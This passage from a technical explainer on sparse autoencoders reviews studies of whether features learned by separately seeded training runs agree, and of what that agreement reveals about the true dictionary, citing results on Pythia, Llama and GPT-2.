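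The result does not test whether different features are independent of one another. It also does not separate the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary, because Spatial-SAE changes the encoder as well as the penalty. Mencattini and colleagues compared Spatial-SAE with the same two-part model without the spatial penalty, and found that the penalty improved the detection of active concepts by up to 6.9 percentage points.

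### Do different seeds find the same directions?

Without the true matrix, researchers can at least train an autoencoder twice with different random starting weights and compare the columns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder column each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of one latent in the other run. Two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on the same data from Pythia-160M in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these had good explanations, so a single run misses interpretable features.

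Agreement fell when the autoencoders had a larger number of latents or of active latents, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues in reply that agreement can be high with suitable methods. It reports an average cosine of 0.80 between matched columns for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. This doesn't directly contradict the 42%, which is a share of latents above a threshold rather than an average cosine. Song and colleagues also used a different part of the model, fewer latents, and the settings that gave the highest agreement. Common features were more stable than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest.

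Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. Around 8% were still unstable after training on ten billion tokens. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to make up for their lower activity.

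The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but they were not random, since together they occupied nearly the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space each time. In a control experiment with an untrained GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically generated explanations could still score well. Checking agreement between seeds can therefore reveal a failure that explanation scores do not, which is another reason for caution about the F1 of 0.83.

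### What agreement says about the true matrix

Two runs can agree on the wrong columns. If their errors point in unrelated directions, the cosine between the runs is roughly the product of their cosines with the true columns, so an agreement of 0.80 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.89 with the truth. But the tilt in the worked example depends on the encoder and the data, not on the seed, so every run would make the same error and the agreement would be perfect.

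Song and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data, first with as many latents as sources (N = 16, M = 8, K = 3). The columns TopK learned scored 0.97 against the true matrix, and agreement between runs was similar. A ReLU autoencoder scored 0.63, barely above the 0.6 that random columns would reach. On GPT-2, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU autoencoders far more consistent than TopK ones of similar sparsity, with only 0.3% of the ReLU features unstable. The data differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but a method's consistency does not reliably indicate its accuracy.

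Disagreement between runs can also have different causes. With 160 latents for 80 true sources, Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoders matched the true columns well, scoring 0.95, but agreed with each other only at 0.77. Several latents could represent the same source, and how they did so varied between runs. With 80 latents for 800 sources, the match to the true columns was only 0.75 and the agreement between runs 0.60, because no run had enough latents for every source.

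Disagreement between runs does not show that the data leave the columns undetermined. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 columns in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lie in a single plane. Their autoencoders found the other 80 in almost every run, but a learned feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Any three columns in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness theorems based on sparsity do not cover them. The identifiability theorem of ICA does cover them, so under its conditions the distribution of x would determine all 20 directions. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of these directions from the same data by grouping observations in which only one unstable feature was active.
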